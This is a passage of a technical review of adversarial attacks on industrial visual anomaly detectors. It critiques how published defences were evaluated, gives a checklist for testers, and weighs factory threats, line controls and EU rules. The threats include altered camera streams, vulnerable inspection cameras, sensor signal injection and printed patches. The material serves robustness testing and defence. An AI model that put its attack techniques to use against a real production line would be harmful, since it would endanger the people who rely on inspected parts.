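| VisA | 8 | 92.5 | 52.9 | 24.4 |

With four reference images on MVTec AD, the first attack lowered AUROC by 38 points, which suggests that an attacker can reduce the detector to little better than guessing. The second attack lowered it by 72 points and reversed most of the detector's rankings.

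The surrogate, the loss and the number of steps all changed between versions, so the table can't show which change mattered most. Running one step with the DistanceProbe and 20 steps with the linear classifier would separate their effects.

The weak attack affected other conclusions in the first version. Khan and Krawczyk reported F1, which combines the share of defects caught with the share of rejected parts that are defective. Under attack, the best F1 at any threshold fell from 97.0% to 84.5%, which is about what a detector would score by rejecting every part, because 73% of MVTec AD's test images show defects.

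They also proposed to flag attacked images by their uncertainty. They converted each anomaly score into a probability p that the part is defective, and found that the entropy of p, which is highest at 0.5, rose under attack. A stronger attack could defeat this check. Lowering p for a defective part from 0.95 to 0.5 raises the entropy from 0.20 to 0.69, but lowering it further to 0.05 returns the entropy to 0.20. The detector would then miss the defect, and the image would not be flagged.

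### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though damaging perturbations exist. Suppose a detector passes its raw output z through a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), to get a score between 0 and 1. At z = 20 the score is about two billionths below 1, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to step in. Attacking z instead of the score solves the problem, and the test remains valid because both rank the images in the same order.

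If a defence rounds pixel values before detection, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Randomised defences give a non-zero gradient, but its direction changes each time it is computed.

### Averaging over randomness

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the standard remedy for random defences. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient for K random draws r₁ to r_K and follows the average:

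g = (1/K) · Σ ∇L(x; rₖ)

Suppose a pixel's true gradient is +1 and the defence adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 to that gradient. A single draw has the right sign only 58% of the time, so an l-infinity attack moves the pixel in the wrong direction 42% of the time. Averaging 20 draws reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 1.1 and gives the right sign 81% of the time. Each step then makes about four times as much progress on average, but needs 20 times as many gradient computations. A long PGD run also averages out some of the noise, because each step uses a new draw.

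Cao and colleagues tested AdvRAD, which adds random noise to the image and scores the repair, with 20 draws per step. On VisA, EOT lowered the average AUROC under the l-infinity attack from 81.3% to 73.9%. More than half of this drop came from three of the 12 products:

| VisA product | Ordinary PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Cashew | 72.4 | 51.2 |
| Candle | 63.3 | 46.2 |
| Chewing gum | 80.1 | 67.7 |
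| Circuit board 4 | 97.6 | 96.0 |
| Average of all 12 | 81.3 | 73.9 |

Cao and colleagues describe AdvRAD as not much affected, which is accurate for circuit boards but not for cashews. They don't report whether more than 20 draws would lower the scores further. They also say the other detectors they compared are deterministic and don't need EOT. But DiffPure, the image-cleaning defence they placed in front of CFA, adds random noise too, so its published scores under ordinary PGD are probably too high.

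When the score varies randomly, the best score among the PGD steps may result more from a lucky draw than from a good perturbation. The tester should average each step's score over several random draws, keep the image with the best average, and then score that image again with new draws.

### Replacing a step in the backward pass

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles steps that have no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real defence to compute the score, but replaces any such step with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. For rounding, the substitute can return its input unchanged, because rounding changes each value only slightly.

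BPDA weakens an attack when its gradient approximation is poor. On MVTec AD, AdvRAD scored 81.1% under ordinary PGD but 88.3% under BPDA, which is supposed to be the stronger attack. AdvRAD's one-step repair consists of a formula and a neural network, and both have ordinary gradients. BPDA therefore had no obvious obstacle to remove, and its approximation may have discarded useful information.

The usual substitute for an image-cleaning step, which treats the step as returning its input during the backward pass, would fail completely on AdvRAD. AdvRAD's score depends on x − x̃, the difference between the image and its repaired copy. With this substitute, x̃ changes exactly as x does, so the difference never changes and the gradient is zero. Cao and colleagues don't say which substitute they used, so the 88.3% is weak evidence of AdvRAD's robustness, and the lower figure of 81.1% remains the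 better estimate.

### Combining several attacks

AutoAttack runs a series of attacks that need little tuning. They include Square, which tries random changes and needs no gradients, and versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. AutoAttack is designed for classifiers, so a tester has to adapt it to a detector's single score.

Cao and colleagues ran it against AdvRAD on four MVTec AD products, with the same 2/255 budget as their PGD attack:

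| Product | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 99.6 | 96.9 | 76.5 | 73.4 |
| Grid | 100 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| Toothbrush | 100 | 95.8 | 73.6 | 65.8 |
| Wood | 98.3 | 95.2 | 72.3 | 64.8 |
| Average | 99.5 | 96.9 | 80.1 | 75.6 |

PGD lowers the average by less than three points, while AutoAttack with EOT lowers it by 24. The average covers products on which AdvRAD did unusually well under PGD, and Cao and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack on the other 11 products. AdvRAD's headline average of 81.1% on MVTec AD is therefore almost certainly too high, by an unknown amount.

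PatchGuard, the vision transformer trained on attacked images, changes much less. Nafez and colleagues report image-level AUROCs on MVTec AD between 69.2% and 74.8% under six attacks, including 71.1% under PGD. The most damaging attack lowers AUROC below the PGD result by 1.9 points on MVTec AD, 1.2 on VisA and 1.4 on BTAD. This is good evidence that 1,000-step PGD came close to the most damage these attacks could do. PatchGuard also has no random step at inspection that could confuse an attacker.

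All six results come from PatchGuard's designers, and a mistake in how they adapted the detector's score could affect all of them. Nafez and colleagues also list a black-box attack and a one-step attack among their tests, but their comparison omits both. The black-box result would be especially useful, because gradient masking can't stop an attack that uses no gradients.

Mirzaei and colleagues do include such attacks in their tests of COBRA, but the results on VisA are odd. COBRA scores 75.2% on clean images, 74.6% under the black-box attack, 74.0% under a one-step attack and 74.9% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack has full access to the model and several methods to choose from, so it should do more damage than either of the simpler attacks. It lowered the score by only 0.3 points, which suggests a problem with how it was adapted. A more recent variant, Adaptive AutoAttack, lowered the score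 to 71.6%.

In a comparison of six attacks on six datasets, PGD with 1,000 steps was never the most damaging. Adaptive AutoAttack gave the lowest AUROC on four datasets, AutoAttack gave the lowest on Fashion-MNIST, and CAA, which chains several attacks together, gave the lowest on the ImageNet subset. The gaps are small, between 0.3 and 3.4 points, but they all mean that COBRA's headline figures are slightly too high.

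### An adaptive attack on the few-shot defence

An adaptive attack takes the whole defence into account. The main results for PatchShift and FeaturePurifier, which add image shifts and feature correction to the few-shot detector, apparently come from an attack that doesn't. Khan and Krawczyk computed those perturbations through the DistanceProbe and introduced a separate attack that differentiates through the defence as well. It averages the gradients over ten random shifts and uses BPDA for the shifting step. These are the results with four reference images and a budget of 8/255:

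| Dataset | Measure | One step | 20-step PGD | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | Image AUROC | 78.2 | 76.2 | 67.1 |
| MVTec AD | PRO | 72.5 | 64.4 | 64.9 |
| VisA | Image AUROC | 73.3 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| VisA | PRO | 81.7 | 72.1 | 79.1 |
| MPDD | Image AUROC | 61.6 | 59.4 | 55.4 |
| MPDD | PRO | 57.3 | 59.2 | 52.1 |

On MVTec AD, the adaptive attack lowers image-level AUROC further, from 76.2% to 67.1%, so the lower figure is a better estimate of the defence's strength. FeaturePurifier alone scores 78.4%, but no adaptive result is reported for it. An adaptive attack would be easy to run because FeaturePurifier is a small network with ordinary gradients and no randomness.

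The adaptive attack is weaker than PGD in three of the six rows, and on VisA's heat maps the gap is seven points. BPDA may be part of the reason. Shifting an image by a known number of pixels only copies pixel values, so ordinary gradients pass through it and the attack doesn't need BPDA's approximation. On MPDD's heat maps, a single step did more damage than 20 steps. None of these attacks optimises PRO directly, so a small reversal needn't indicate a fault.

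Khan and Krawczyk's conclusion that the adaptive test rules out gradient masking is too strong, because an attack that sometimes does worse than a simpler one can't establish the worst case. AutoAttack's Square attack needs only scores, so it could query the real memory bank with the whole defence in place, contrary to their argument that AutoAttack would need the DistanceProbe surrogate and would therefore add little.

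### What the surrogate may miss

Because the real memory bank scores the final images, a poor surrogate can only make the evaluation underestimate the detector's vulnerability. The DistanceProbe was trained only on normal patches, so its gradients are probably least reliable on defective ones, where the attack has to move the patch's features back towards the bank. The published figures may therefore understate missed defects in particular.

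A tester could check whether a reported robustness is real by attacking normal and defective images separately. The tester could also retrain the probe during the attack, adding the altered patches and their true distances to its training set. If the attack does much more damage with the retrained probe, the original probe was too weak.

FeaturePurifier may also have overfitted to one particular attack. It learned to correct perturbations made with the DistanceProbe, and Khan and Krawczyk then tested it with perturbations made the same way, at the same budget. Testing it with perturbations made from a different surrogate, or from the true distances, would show whether it also protects against other attacks.

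### Attacked scores above clean scores

COBRA's carpet result is one of three in which AUROC rises under attack, which a sound attack on a detector with fixed scores can't cause:

| Test | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD carpets | 60.7 | 84.9 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 92.8 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10 as normal, MNIST as anomalies | 80.8 | 85.8 |

COBRA adds no noise during inspection, so chance variation in its scores can't explain the increases. A typing error in the final tables is also unlikely for carpets and MNIST, because the published averages match the category figures as printed, and swapping the clean and attacked values would change the averages.

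The attack may have moved scores in the wrong direction, for example because it had a sign error or kept a bad final image. The clean and attacked tests may also have used different models or settings. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

An attack that visibly fails on carpets may also have failed less visibly elsewhere. If a faulty attack lowers AUROC by five points where a good one would lower it by 30, the result in the table still looks plausible. Rerunning the attack with the original image as one of the candidates would remove the impossible values, but it is more important to find their cause.

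A randomized detector can score slightly higher under a stronger attack even when the test contains no error. For example, AdvRAD's AUROC on one VisA circuit board is 96.2% under ordinary l2 PGD and 97.2% with EOT. Repeating the test with new noise would show whether a one-point difference is more than random variation.

### Reading a curve over budgets

AUROC should never rise as the budget grows, and it should keep falling until it reaches zero. COBRA's results follow the first rule, but the shape of the curve varies greatly between datasets:

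| l-infinity budget | MVTec AD | VisA | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.1 | 75.2 | 93.1 |
| 1/255 | 81.6 | 74.6 | 91.1 |
| 2/255 | 75.1 | 73.8 | 90.2 |
| 3/255 | 64.7 | 67.2 | 89.9 |
| 4/255 | 56.1 | 52.9 | 89.6 |
| 8/255 | 34.2 | 30.7 | 89.1 |

On VisA, COBRA loses only 1.4 points up to 2/255 and then 21 points by 4/255. Khan and Krawczyk treat such sudden drops as typical of masked gradients. But Mirzaei and colleagues in places give 2/255 as the training budget for large images, so the drop may instead occur because the training doesn't protect against larger perturbations.

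The Fashion-MNIST curve is almost flat, which could mean that the attack has stalled or that eight grey levels are too few to matter in small pictures of clothing on a black background. Only tests with larger budgets would show which explanation is right.

Khan and Krawczyk extend the curve for their own defence to 16/255, where AUROC is still 67.0% on MVTec AD and 54.3% on VisA. They take the smooth decline as a sign of real robustness. However, a weak attack can also produce a smooth curve, and their curve stops well before the detector has failed.

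### When papers disagree

Cao and colleagues and Mirzaei and colleagues both tested the autoencoder defence PLS on MVTec AD at 2/255. Their results differ more on clean images (46.4% and 63.6%) than under attack (16.0% and 24.4%), so they evidently attacked different versions of the model. Cao and colleagues' version scores 0.8% on clean images of screws and 7.9% on clean images of grids, compared with 57.6% and 72.1% for the other version. At 0.8%, the detector ranks almost every pair of normal and defective screws in the wrong order even without an attack. Something was probably wrong with this version, and comparing a new defence with it makes the new defence look better than it should.

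Nafez and colleagues report a clean AUROC of 63.8% for PLS, close to Mirzaei and colleagues' figure. This is weak confirmation because the COBRA and PatchGuard papers share three authors, including Nafez.

Khan and Krawczyk's tests of PatchGuard come nearer to an outside check. The table gives clean and attacked image-level AUROCs at 8/255:

| Dataset | PatchGuard's designers, 1,000 steps | Khan and Krawczyk, 20 steps |
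|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 88.1 → 71.1 | 92.7 → 68.3 |
| VisA | 88.5 → 74.3 | 90.8 → 75.8 |
| MPDD | 85.4 → 68.6 | 85.8 → 70.6 |

The attacked figures agree to within three points, which suggests that other teams can reproduce PatchGuard's basic result. On MVTec AD, the 20-step attack gave a lower AUROC than the 1,000-step attack. The higher clean score suggests that the trained models differed, so the lower AUROC doesn't show that 20 steps make a stronger attack than 1,000.

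Khan and Krawczyk say they reran COBRA too, but their four figures for it match the published ones to the decimal. A new run with a different number of steps would be unlikely to produce identical figures, so they were probably copied and shouldn't count as a replication.

No outside team appears to have published an attempt to break COBRA, PatchGuard, AdvRAD or the few-shot defence. Repeating a standard attack is useful, but it doesn't replace a search for each defence's specific weaknesses by someone with an incentive to find them.

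### A checklist for testers

The order matters, because the early checks are cheap and catch errors that would spoil the later ones.

1. **Remove the limit.** Set the l-infinity budget to 1, so that every pixel can take any value. The attacker could then turn each defective image into a good one and each good image into a defective one, so AUROC must reach 0%. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so AUROC can't stay above 50%. If either test fails, repair the attack before going on.
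2. **Include the original image among the candidates.** Keep whichever version serves the attacker best. For a random detector, compare average scores and use new draws for the final result.
3. **Add steps and random starts** until AUROC stops falling.
4. **Attack the complete defence.** Use EOT for random steps and increase the number of draws until the result settles. Use BPDA only where ordinary gradients fail, and compare it with plain PGD.
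5. **Check any surrogate against the real score.** Retrain it on altered patches, and don't rely only on the surrogate that helped to train the defence.
6. **Run an attack without gradients**, such as Square. If it does more damage than PGD, suspect gradient masking.
7. **Combine the attacks.** For each image, keep the most damaging result from all of them, then compute AUROC once.
8. **Plot AUROC against the budget** from zero to the point where the detector fails completely. Look for rises, flat stretches and sudden drops, and rerun the attack with more steps wherever they occur.
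9. **Give the model and code to another team** and ask them to design their own attack.

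## What the vulnerability means for factory quality control

The number of faulty parts an attack would let through to customers depends on the line's output, its defect rate, the detector's threshold and whether anyone can alter the images.

### One day on a production line

Suppose a line makes 10,000 parts a day and 100 of them are defective. At the factory's threshold, the detector catches 95% of the defects and rejects 2% of the good parts. The table compares an ordinary day with two days under attack. The attack figures are for the worst case, in which the attacker alters every image they want to and every altered image crosses the threshold.

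| Day | Defects caught | Defects missed | Good parts passed | Good parts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95 | 5 | 9,702 | 198 |
| Every defect hidden | 0 | 100 | 9,702 | 198 |
| Every good part made to fail | 95 | 5 | 0 | 9,900 |

On an ordinary day the detector rejects 293 parts, about two thirds of which are good. Rechecking all 293 takes a worker about 49 minutes at ten seconds each.

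When the attacker hides every defect, 100 faulty parts leave the factory instead of five. This mainly hurts the customers who fit the parts and, for parts like brake components, the people who rely on them. The manufacturer later pays for returns and recalls.

When the attacker makes good parts fail, the factory suffers most. Rechecking all 9,995 rejected parts would take nearly 28 hours, but in practice the line would stop long before then. If it runs around the clock, a part arrives every 8.6 seconds, so a supervisor who halts the line after 50 rejects in a row would stop it in about seven minutes. The damage is then lost production and late deliveries.

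In this example, the first attack adds 95 missed defects and the second adds 9,702 false rejects. Assuming the line kept running, the first attack would cost more only if a missed defect cost more than about 102 times as much as a false reject. This is easily true for a brake part but may not be for a cheap screw.

The example assumes a better detector than those Baitieva and colleagues tested. If PatchCore passed only 16.5% of good parts, as it did on VAD, this line would reject about 8,270 good parts a day even without an attack. The highest pass rate they report across eight detectors and eight datasets would still mean rejecting about 1,700. Their tests allowed only 2% of defects to be missed, while the example allows 5%, so the performance gap is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest.

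### Altering the image after the camera takes it

In published tests, PGD changes the digital image just before the detector processes it. To do the same in a factory, an attacker needs the model or a close copy, and a way to alter images between the camera and the detector.

Many factory cameras send their pictures by GigE Vision, a standard for transmitting images over ordinary network cables. Quality Magazine's *Machine Vision* describes it as a preferred choice for industrial use. In *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, Peri and Wool (2024) attacked a GigE Vision camera in a test car. With access to the car's internal network, they replaced whole frames, horizontal strips or small patches of the picture, for example to insert a stop sign. Nothing in their setup authenticated the images, and the standard does not require receiving software to check that frame numbers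 arrive in order.

Peri and Wool assumed that the attacker had no time to capture the current frame, alter it and send it on. Their attacker inserted material prepared in advance, or edited the previous frame. Editing the previous frame works in a car because successive frames are nearly identical. On a production line the next frame shows a different part, and a perturbation computed for one part may not work on another. But a line that photographs one part every few seconds leaves an attacker more time than live video does. Whether PGD could finish in time depends on how long the inspection system waits for each picture.

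An attacker might also take over the camera. Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, found nine vulnerabilities in the Cognex IS2000M-120, an inspection camera that processes its own images. Someone who could intercept traffic on the camera's network segment could gain full control of it. A user with limited rights could become an administrator, and someone with limited access to the engineering workstation could tamper with the backup files that an administrator later loads onto the camera. The flaws affect four series of Cognex cameras. Cognex planned no patches and advised customers to move to newer models.

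### Interfering with the sensor

An image sensor turns light into electrical signals and then into numbers, and radio waves can disturb those signals. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (Köhler, Baker and Martinovic, 2021) describes a test of this on a camera sold for industrial automation and quality assurance. CCD sensors, an older type still used in some professional cameras, pass the charge from all their pixels through a single measuring unit, so a well-timed signal can brighten individual pixels. With an antenna 3 cm away, the researchers made a conference banner appear in the camera's picture clearly enough for Google's image recognition service to read the text.

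That is much less control than PGD requires. The signal can only brighten pixels, while PGD usually darkens many too. The attacker can't see the camera's output, so they can't predict where the pattern will appear, and it can drift from frame to frame. At the 100 milliwatts that Köhler and colleagues used, the effect disappeared beyond 50 cm, although they expect that more power or a directional antenna would extend the range.

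Köhler and colleagues found no effect on two cameras with CMOS sensors, the type in most modern cameras. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did disturb a CMOS camera, from 5 to 20 cm away, using 1 to 5 watts, at least ten times as much power. They aimed at the cable between the sensor and the processing board, which acts as an antenna. This produced coloured stripes and speckles that anyone looking at the picture would notice. They also point out that meeting the usual standards for electromagnetic interference doesn't protect a camera, because those standards deal with accidental interference.

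### Changing the part, the light or the lens

An attacker with no access to the electronics could try to change what the camera photographs. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, used a projector to cast PGD patterns onto real objects, and made an image classifier label a metal stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attack worked only after they measured and corrected for the way the projector and the object's surface changed the colours. They conclude that the projected pattern will always be noticeable, and that reflective or very bright surfaces are hard to attack. Polished metal parts would therefore be poor targets.

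Researchers have studied printed patches more thoroughly. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) tested patches attached to seven everyday objects, such as a laptop and a stop sign, each photographed from about 300 positions on average. A patch succeeded if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Distance | Less than 15° from the optimised view | 15° to 45° | 45° or more |
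|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6 | 30.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7 | 49.0 | 66.9 |
| Over 3 m | 24.7 | 20.2 | – |

The overall success rate was 45%. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, also found that distance weakens patches. They photographed 30 patches designed to hide people from detection software. The software's average precision, a measure of how well it finds people, recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance increased to nine metres. Brighter light also weakened the patches.

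Distance gives a factory little protection, because an inspection camera usually views each part from close by and at a fixed angle, and an attacker can design the patch for exactly that view. The size and conspicuousness of these patches protect the factory more. An anomaly detector trained only on good parts should flag a sticker as a defect, so a patch suits an attacker who wants false alarms, though an ordinary sticker might work just as well. Hiding a scratch under a patch that itself looks like normal material would be much harder.

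An attacker could also tamper with the camera's lens. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes how a small scratch on a lens or its protective cover can look like ordinary wear but mislead software that estimates distances. On an inspection line, the scratch would put the same pattern over every picture, so the attacker couldn't adapt it to each part. It would probably raise the anomaly scores of many parts at once, and a technician would check the camera.

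None of these physical experiments tested an industrial anomaly detector or measured how much of a 2/255 perturbation survives printing and photography. Most of it would probably be lost, because sensor noise can easily hide a change of two grey levels and the pattern has to line up with the pixels. The very low AUROCs in the benchmark studies therefore apply to an attacker who can edit the digital image, and the physical experiments don't show that a sticker or a lamp could achieve the same.

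### Recorded incidents

The studies and security notices cited here describe no case of anyone using PGD, or any similar perturbation, against a working inspection line. The nearest evidence is a September 2025 advisory on the Cognex cameras from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which reported no known public exploitation of the flaws. According to SecurityWeek, a security news site, CISA noted that factories use the company's products worldwide, including in critical manufacturing.

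A lack of reports is weak evidence that attacks don't happen, because a defect missed due to an attack looks like any other missed defect, and manufacturers have little reason to publicise one. Still, a factory weighing this risk has laboratory demonstrations to go on, but no record of losses from which to estimate how often attacks occur.

### Why would an attacker bother with PGD?

Someone who can edit the image stream can usually do something simpler than PGD. They could replace the picture of a cracked part with a saved picture of a good one, much as Peri and Wool inserted stop signs, without needing gradients or the model. Someone who controls the camera could change the inspection job.

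Attackers also have limited access to the inspection system. According to Quality Magazine, a typical GigE Vision installation uses a dedicated network card to separate the camera from general traffic. Many inspection stations sit inside enclosures with fixed lamps, which leave little room for a projector. An antenna that has to be within 20 cm of the camera is hard for attackers to install unless they are already inside the factory.

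This objection is right for crude sabotage, but PGD is more useful to an attacker who expects an investigation. Suppose a customer returns a cracked part and the factory has kept its inspection picture. If the attacker had substituted another picture, an engineer could see that it shows no crack, which would be strong evidence of tampering. A picture altered by PGD still shows the crack and looks genuine, so an engineer who saw its low anomaly score would probably blame the detector.

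A closed network protects the images better than it protects the model, because an outsider can build an approximate copy of the model from a public feature extractor. The attacker still needs a way to insert the altered image, so this matters most when a supplier, contractor or employee has limited access to the line and an accomplice has the technical skill.

The test is useful even to a factory that expects no attackers. If a change of two grey levels can reverse the ranking of good and defective parts, the detector's scores depend on details that no inspector would consider relevant. That is a reason to be careful about trusting the detector outside the conditions in which engineers tested it, though ordinary changes won't necessarily do similar damage.

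### Changes that nobody intended

Lamps age, technicians knock cameras out of position, and someone replaces a worn conveyor belt with one of a different colour. In *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision*, Diaz-Bone, Caraballo and colleagues (2026) simulated a drastic version of the belt change by replacing the backgrounds of MVTec AD objects with random textures, then tested six detectors on the ten object categories. Their figures are percentages, probably pixel-level AUROCs, since they resemble these detectors' usual pixel-level results.

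| Detector | Original backgrounds | Replaced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| U-Flow | 98.1 | 96.3 |
| PaDiM | 96.9 | 88.3 |
| PatchCore | 98.2 | 89.1 |
| FRE | 97.3 | 80.8 |
| Reverse Distillation | 97.4 | 80.9 |
| MMR | 97.2 | 80.5 |

Diaz-Bone and colleagues report losses of 1.7 to 16 points, though their averages range from 1.8 to 16.8. Results for individual products vary much more. MMR, which learns to reconstruct the features of partly hidden images, falls from 95.2% to 62.8% on metal nuts, while U-Flow, a normalizing-flow detector, improves from 95.7% to 97.4% on bottles.

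In AeBAD-S's real photographs of aero-engine blades, however, a new viewpoint harms detection more than new lighting or a new background. In the results that Diaz-Bone and colleagues compiled, PatchCore's image-level AUROC is 75.2% under the same conditions as in training, 74.6% in different lighting and 74.1% against a different background, but 60.1% from a different viewpoint. MMR also does worst from a new viewpoint, at 79.9%, and does slightly better in the new lighting than in the old. The background changes in AeBAD-S are probably milder than random textures, which would explain their small effect. A factory inspecting similar parts may need to fix a loose camera bracket more urgently than an ageing lamp.

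A test of accidental robustness measures how well a detector copes with changes that are likely to occur, while a test of worst-case robustness searches for the most damaging change within a budget, however unlikely that change is to arise by chance. PatchCore still scores 89.1% on new backgrounds, which change large areas of the picture by many grey levels but were not chosen to mislead it. The PGD attack by Nafez and colleagues changed no value by more than eight levels, but every part of the perturbation was chosen to mislead PatchCore, and its pixel-level AUROC fell to 4.2%.

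Protection against attacks doesn't guarantee protection against accidental changes in the image. Brightening a 256 by 256 colour image by a single grey level produces a perturbation of l2 length 1.74, so a defence that guarantees its decisions only up to a length of 0.2 doesn't cover a lamp that has become very slightly brighter. Moving the camera by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by dozens of grey levels, far more than the 8 grey levels (8/255) used to train PatchGuard.

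A factory needs to test its detector against both deliberate attacks and accidental changes in imaging conditions. The tests for accidental changes should come first because those changes are certain to happen. Engineers can photograph the same good and defective parts with a dimmer lamp, a slightly turned camera and a dirty background, then count the errors at the threshold already in use. Baitieva and colleagues warn that PatchCore's use of the middle layers of its feature extractor makes it more stable when conditions drift but less sensitive to small defects.

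### Controls on the line

Most practical controls limit access or check for changes in results. They don't require a new detector, but each leaves some attacks possible.

| Control | What it can stop or reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated images on a separate network | Changes made between the camera and the detector | A camera under the attacker's control; changes to the sensor signal, lens, light or part |
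| Sealed model files | Theft or replacement of the model, memory bank or threshold | A copy built from a public feature extractor |
| Random manual checks of passed parts | Defects hidden on a large scale | A few selected parts |
| A second type of sensor | Attacks on the camera alone | Defects that only the camera can register |
| Alarms on reject rates and score drift | Large attacks in either direction; lamp and camera faults | A few selected parts |
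| Test parts with known condition | Lens damage, lighting changes and attacks on every image | Attacks that leave the test parts alone |

To authenticate an image, the camera computes a short code from the pixels and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the code and rejects the image if the two differ, so it would detect a change of even one grey level in one pixel made in transit. Authentication is the most direct defence against a digital PGD attack, but it can't detect changes that happen before the camera computes the code. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, produced rainbow-coloured bands by disturbing the signal before it became digital, and conventional integrity checks would accept the resulting image as genuine.

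Monitoring the sensor can fill part of that gap. Many sensors have a strip of covered pixels that never receive light, and Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat unexpected readings there as a sign of interference. Their method distinguishes attacked images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of up to 99.6%. Its equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the missed-attack and false-alarm rates are equal, is 2.7% at best. If that rate applied to each inspection picture, the line in the example would get about 270 false alarms a day, so a factory would need a stricter threshold or several suspicious pictures in a row before acting.

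For cameras that can't authenticate their images, Peri and Wool suggest changing the width of each frame at random and checking that the received picture matches. In a car, this limited the best attack to a 0.2% chance of showing a stop sign for 0.2 seconds, which is less than the roughly 2.5 seconds it takes to stop the vehicle. The result is less reassuring for a factory, where a single accepted picture can be enough to pass a defective part.

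Sealing the model means encrypting its files, restricting who can read them and checking a digital signature before the detector loads them. The Cognex backup flaw is an example of what can go wrong if any user can edit such files. The memory bank and the threshold should have the same protection as the network, since an attacker who can raise the threshold doesn't need to alter any images.

Tracking the daily reject count takes little effort and can reveal an attack that hides many defects. The line in the example rejects 293 parts on an ordinary day and 198 when an attacker hides every defect. If parts vary independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 17, so a drop of 95 stands out. Real lines vary more, because defects tend to come in batches. An attacker who hides ten defects lowers the count by nine or ten, which is too small a drop to notice.

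Manual checks have a similar limit. Suppose inspectors examine 300 randomly chosen parts that the detector passed, about 3% of them, and recognise every defect. If the attacker hides all the day's defects, the inspectors have a 96% chance of finding at least one and will find three on average. On an ordinary day the chance is about 15%, so finding one defect is weak evidence of an attack, but finding several is a reason to investigate. If the attacker hides only ten defects, the chance of finding any is just over a third. The inspectors need to examine the parts themselves, because the attacker may have replaced the stored pictures.

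Amos (2025), in *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*, recommends comparing the camera's result with other readings, such as torque or pressure, and having a person review any mismatches. This works only if the second sensor responds to the same fault. A scale can reveal a missing component but not a hairline scratch, and a second camera running the same feature extractor may fail in the same way. Amos also suggests randomly cropping, compressing or blurring each image. That may hinder a simple attack, but not one that averages over the random changes.

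Some systems already send doubtful parts to people. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, 2026) proposes a print check followed by an anomaly detector and a defect classifier, with human review of uncertain cases, but the complete sequence has not yet been tested. Using several stages gives an attacker more to defeat. Human review helps less, because a strong attack can make a wrong result look certain.

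Replacing the detector with an attack-resistant one is harder to justify on most lines. Suppose a line produces 100 defects a day, and the resistant detector catches 90% of them on ordinary days instead of 95%. It misses five more a day, or 1,250 more over 250 working days, while an attack that hides every defect for a day adds 95 misses. Even if the resistant detector stopped attacks completely, it would reduce the number of missed defects only if the line would otherwise have more than 13 such days a year. Replacement is easier to justify if one missed part could kill someone and an attacker might choose which part to hide, or if the defence barely reduces accuracy in ordinary use, as Khan and Krawczyk report for theirs on MVTec AD.

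### European rules

Three European Union laws are relevant to inspection systems, but none sets a minimum accuracy under attack. The AI Act comes closest. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and names adversarial examples among the threats that developers should address where appropriate. Ordinary quality inspection, such as sorting scratched capsules from good ones, is probably not high-risk, because it isn't among the Act's listed uses and doesn't normally serve a safety function. A camera that also stops a machine when a worker's hand is in the way could count as high-risk.

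Under the AI Act's original timetable, its high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Companies should check the current text of the Act before relying on either set of dates.

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires safety-related control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious interference that could create a hazard. A detector that passes a scratched part doesn't usually make the inspection machine itself dangerous, so this requirement will seldom cover the attacks described here.

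The Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to affect the camera and its software, because it covers most products that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The main duties, which include secure design and fixing vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, start on 11 December 2027. These duties generally don't apply to products sold before that date unless someone substantially modifies them, so a factory with older cameras can't rely on the Act to get them patched.
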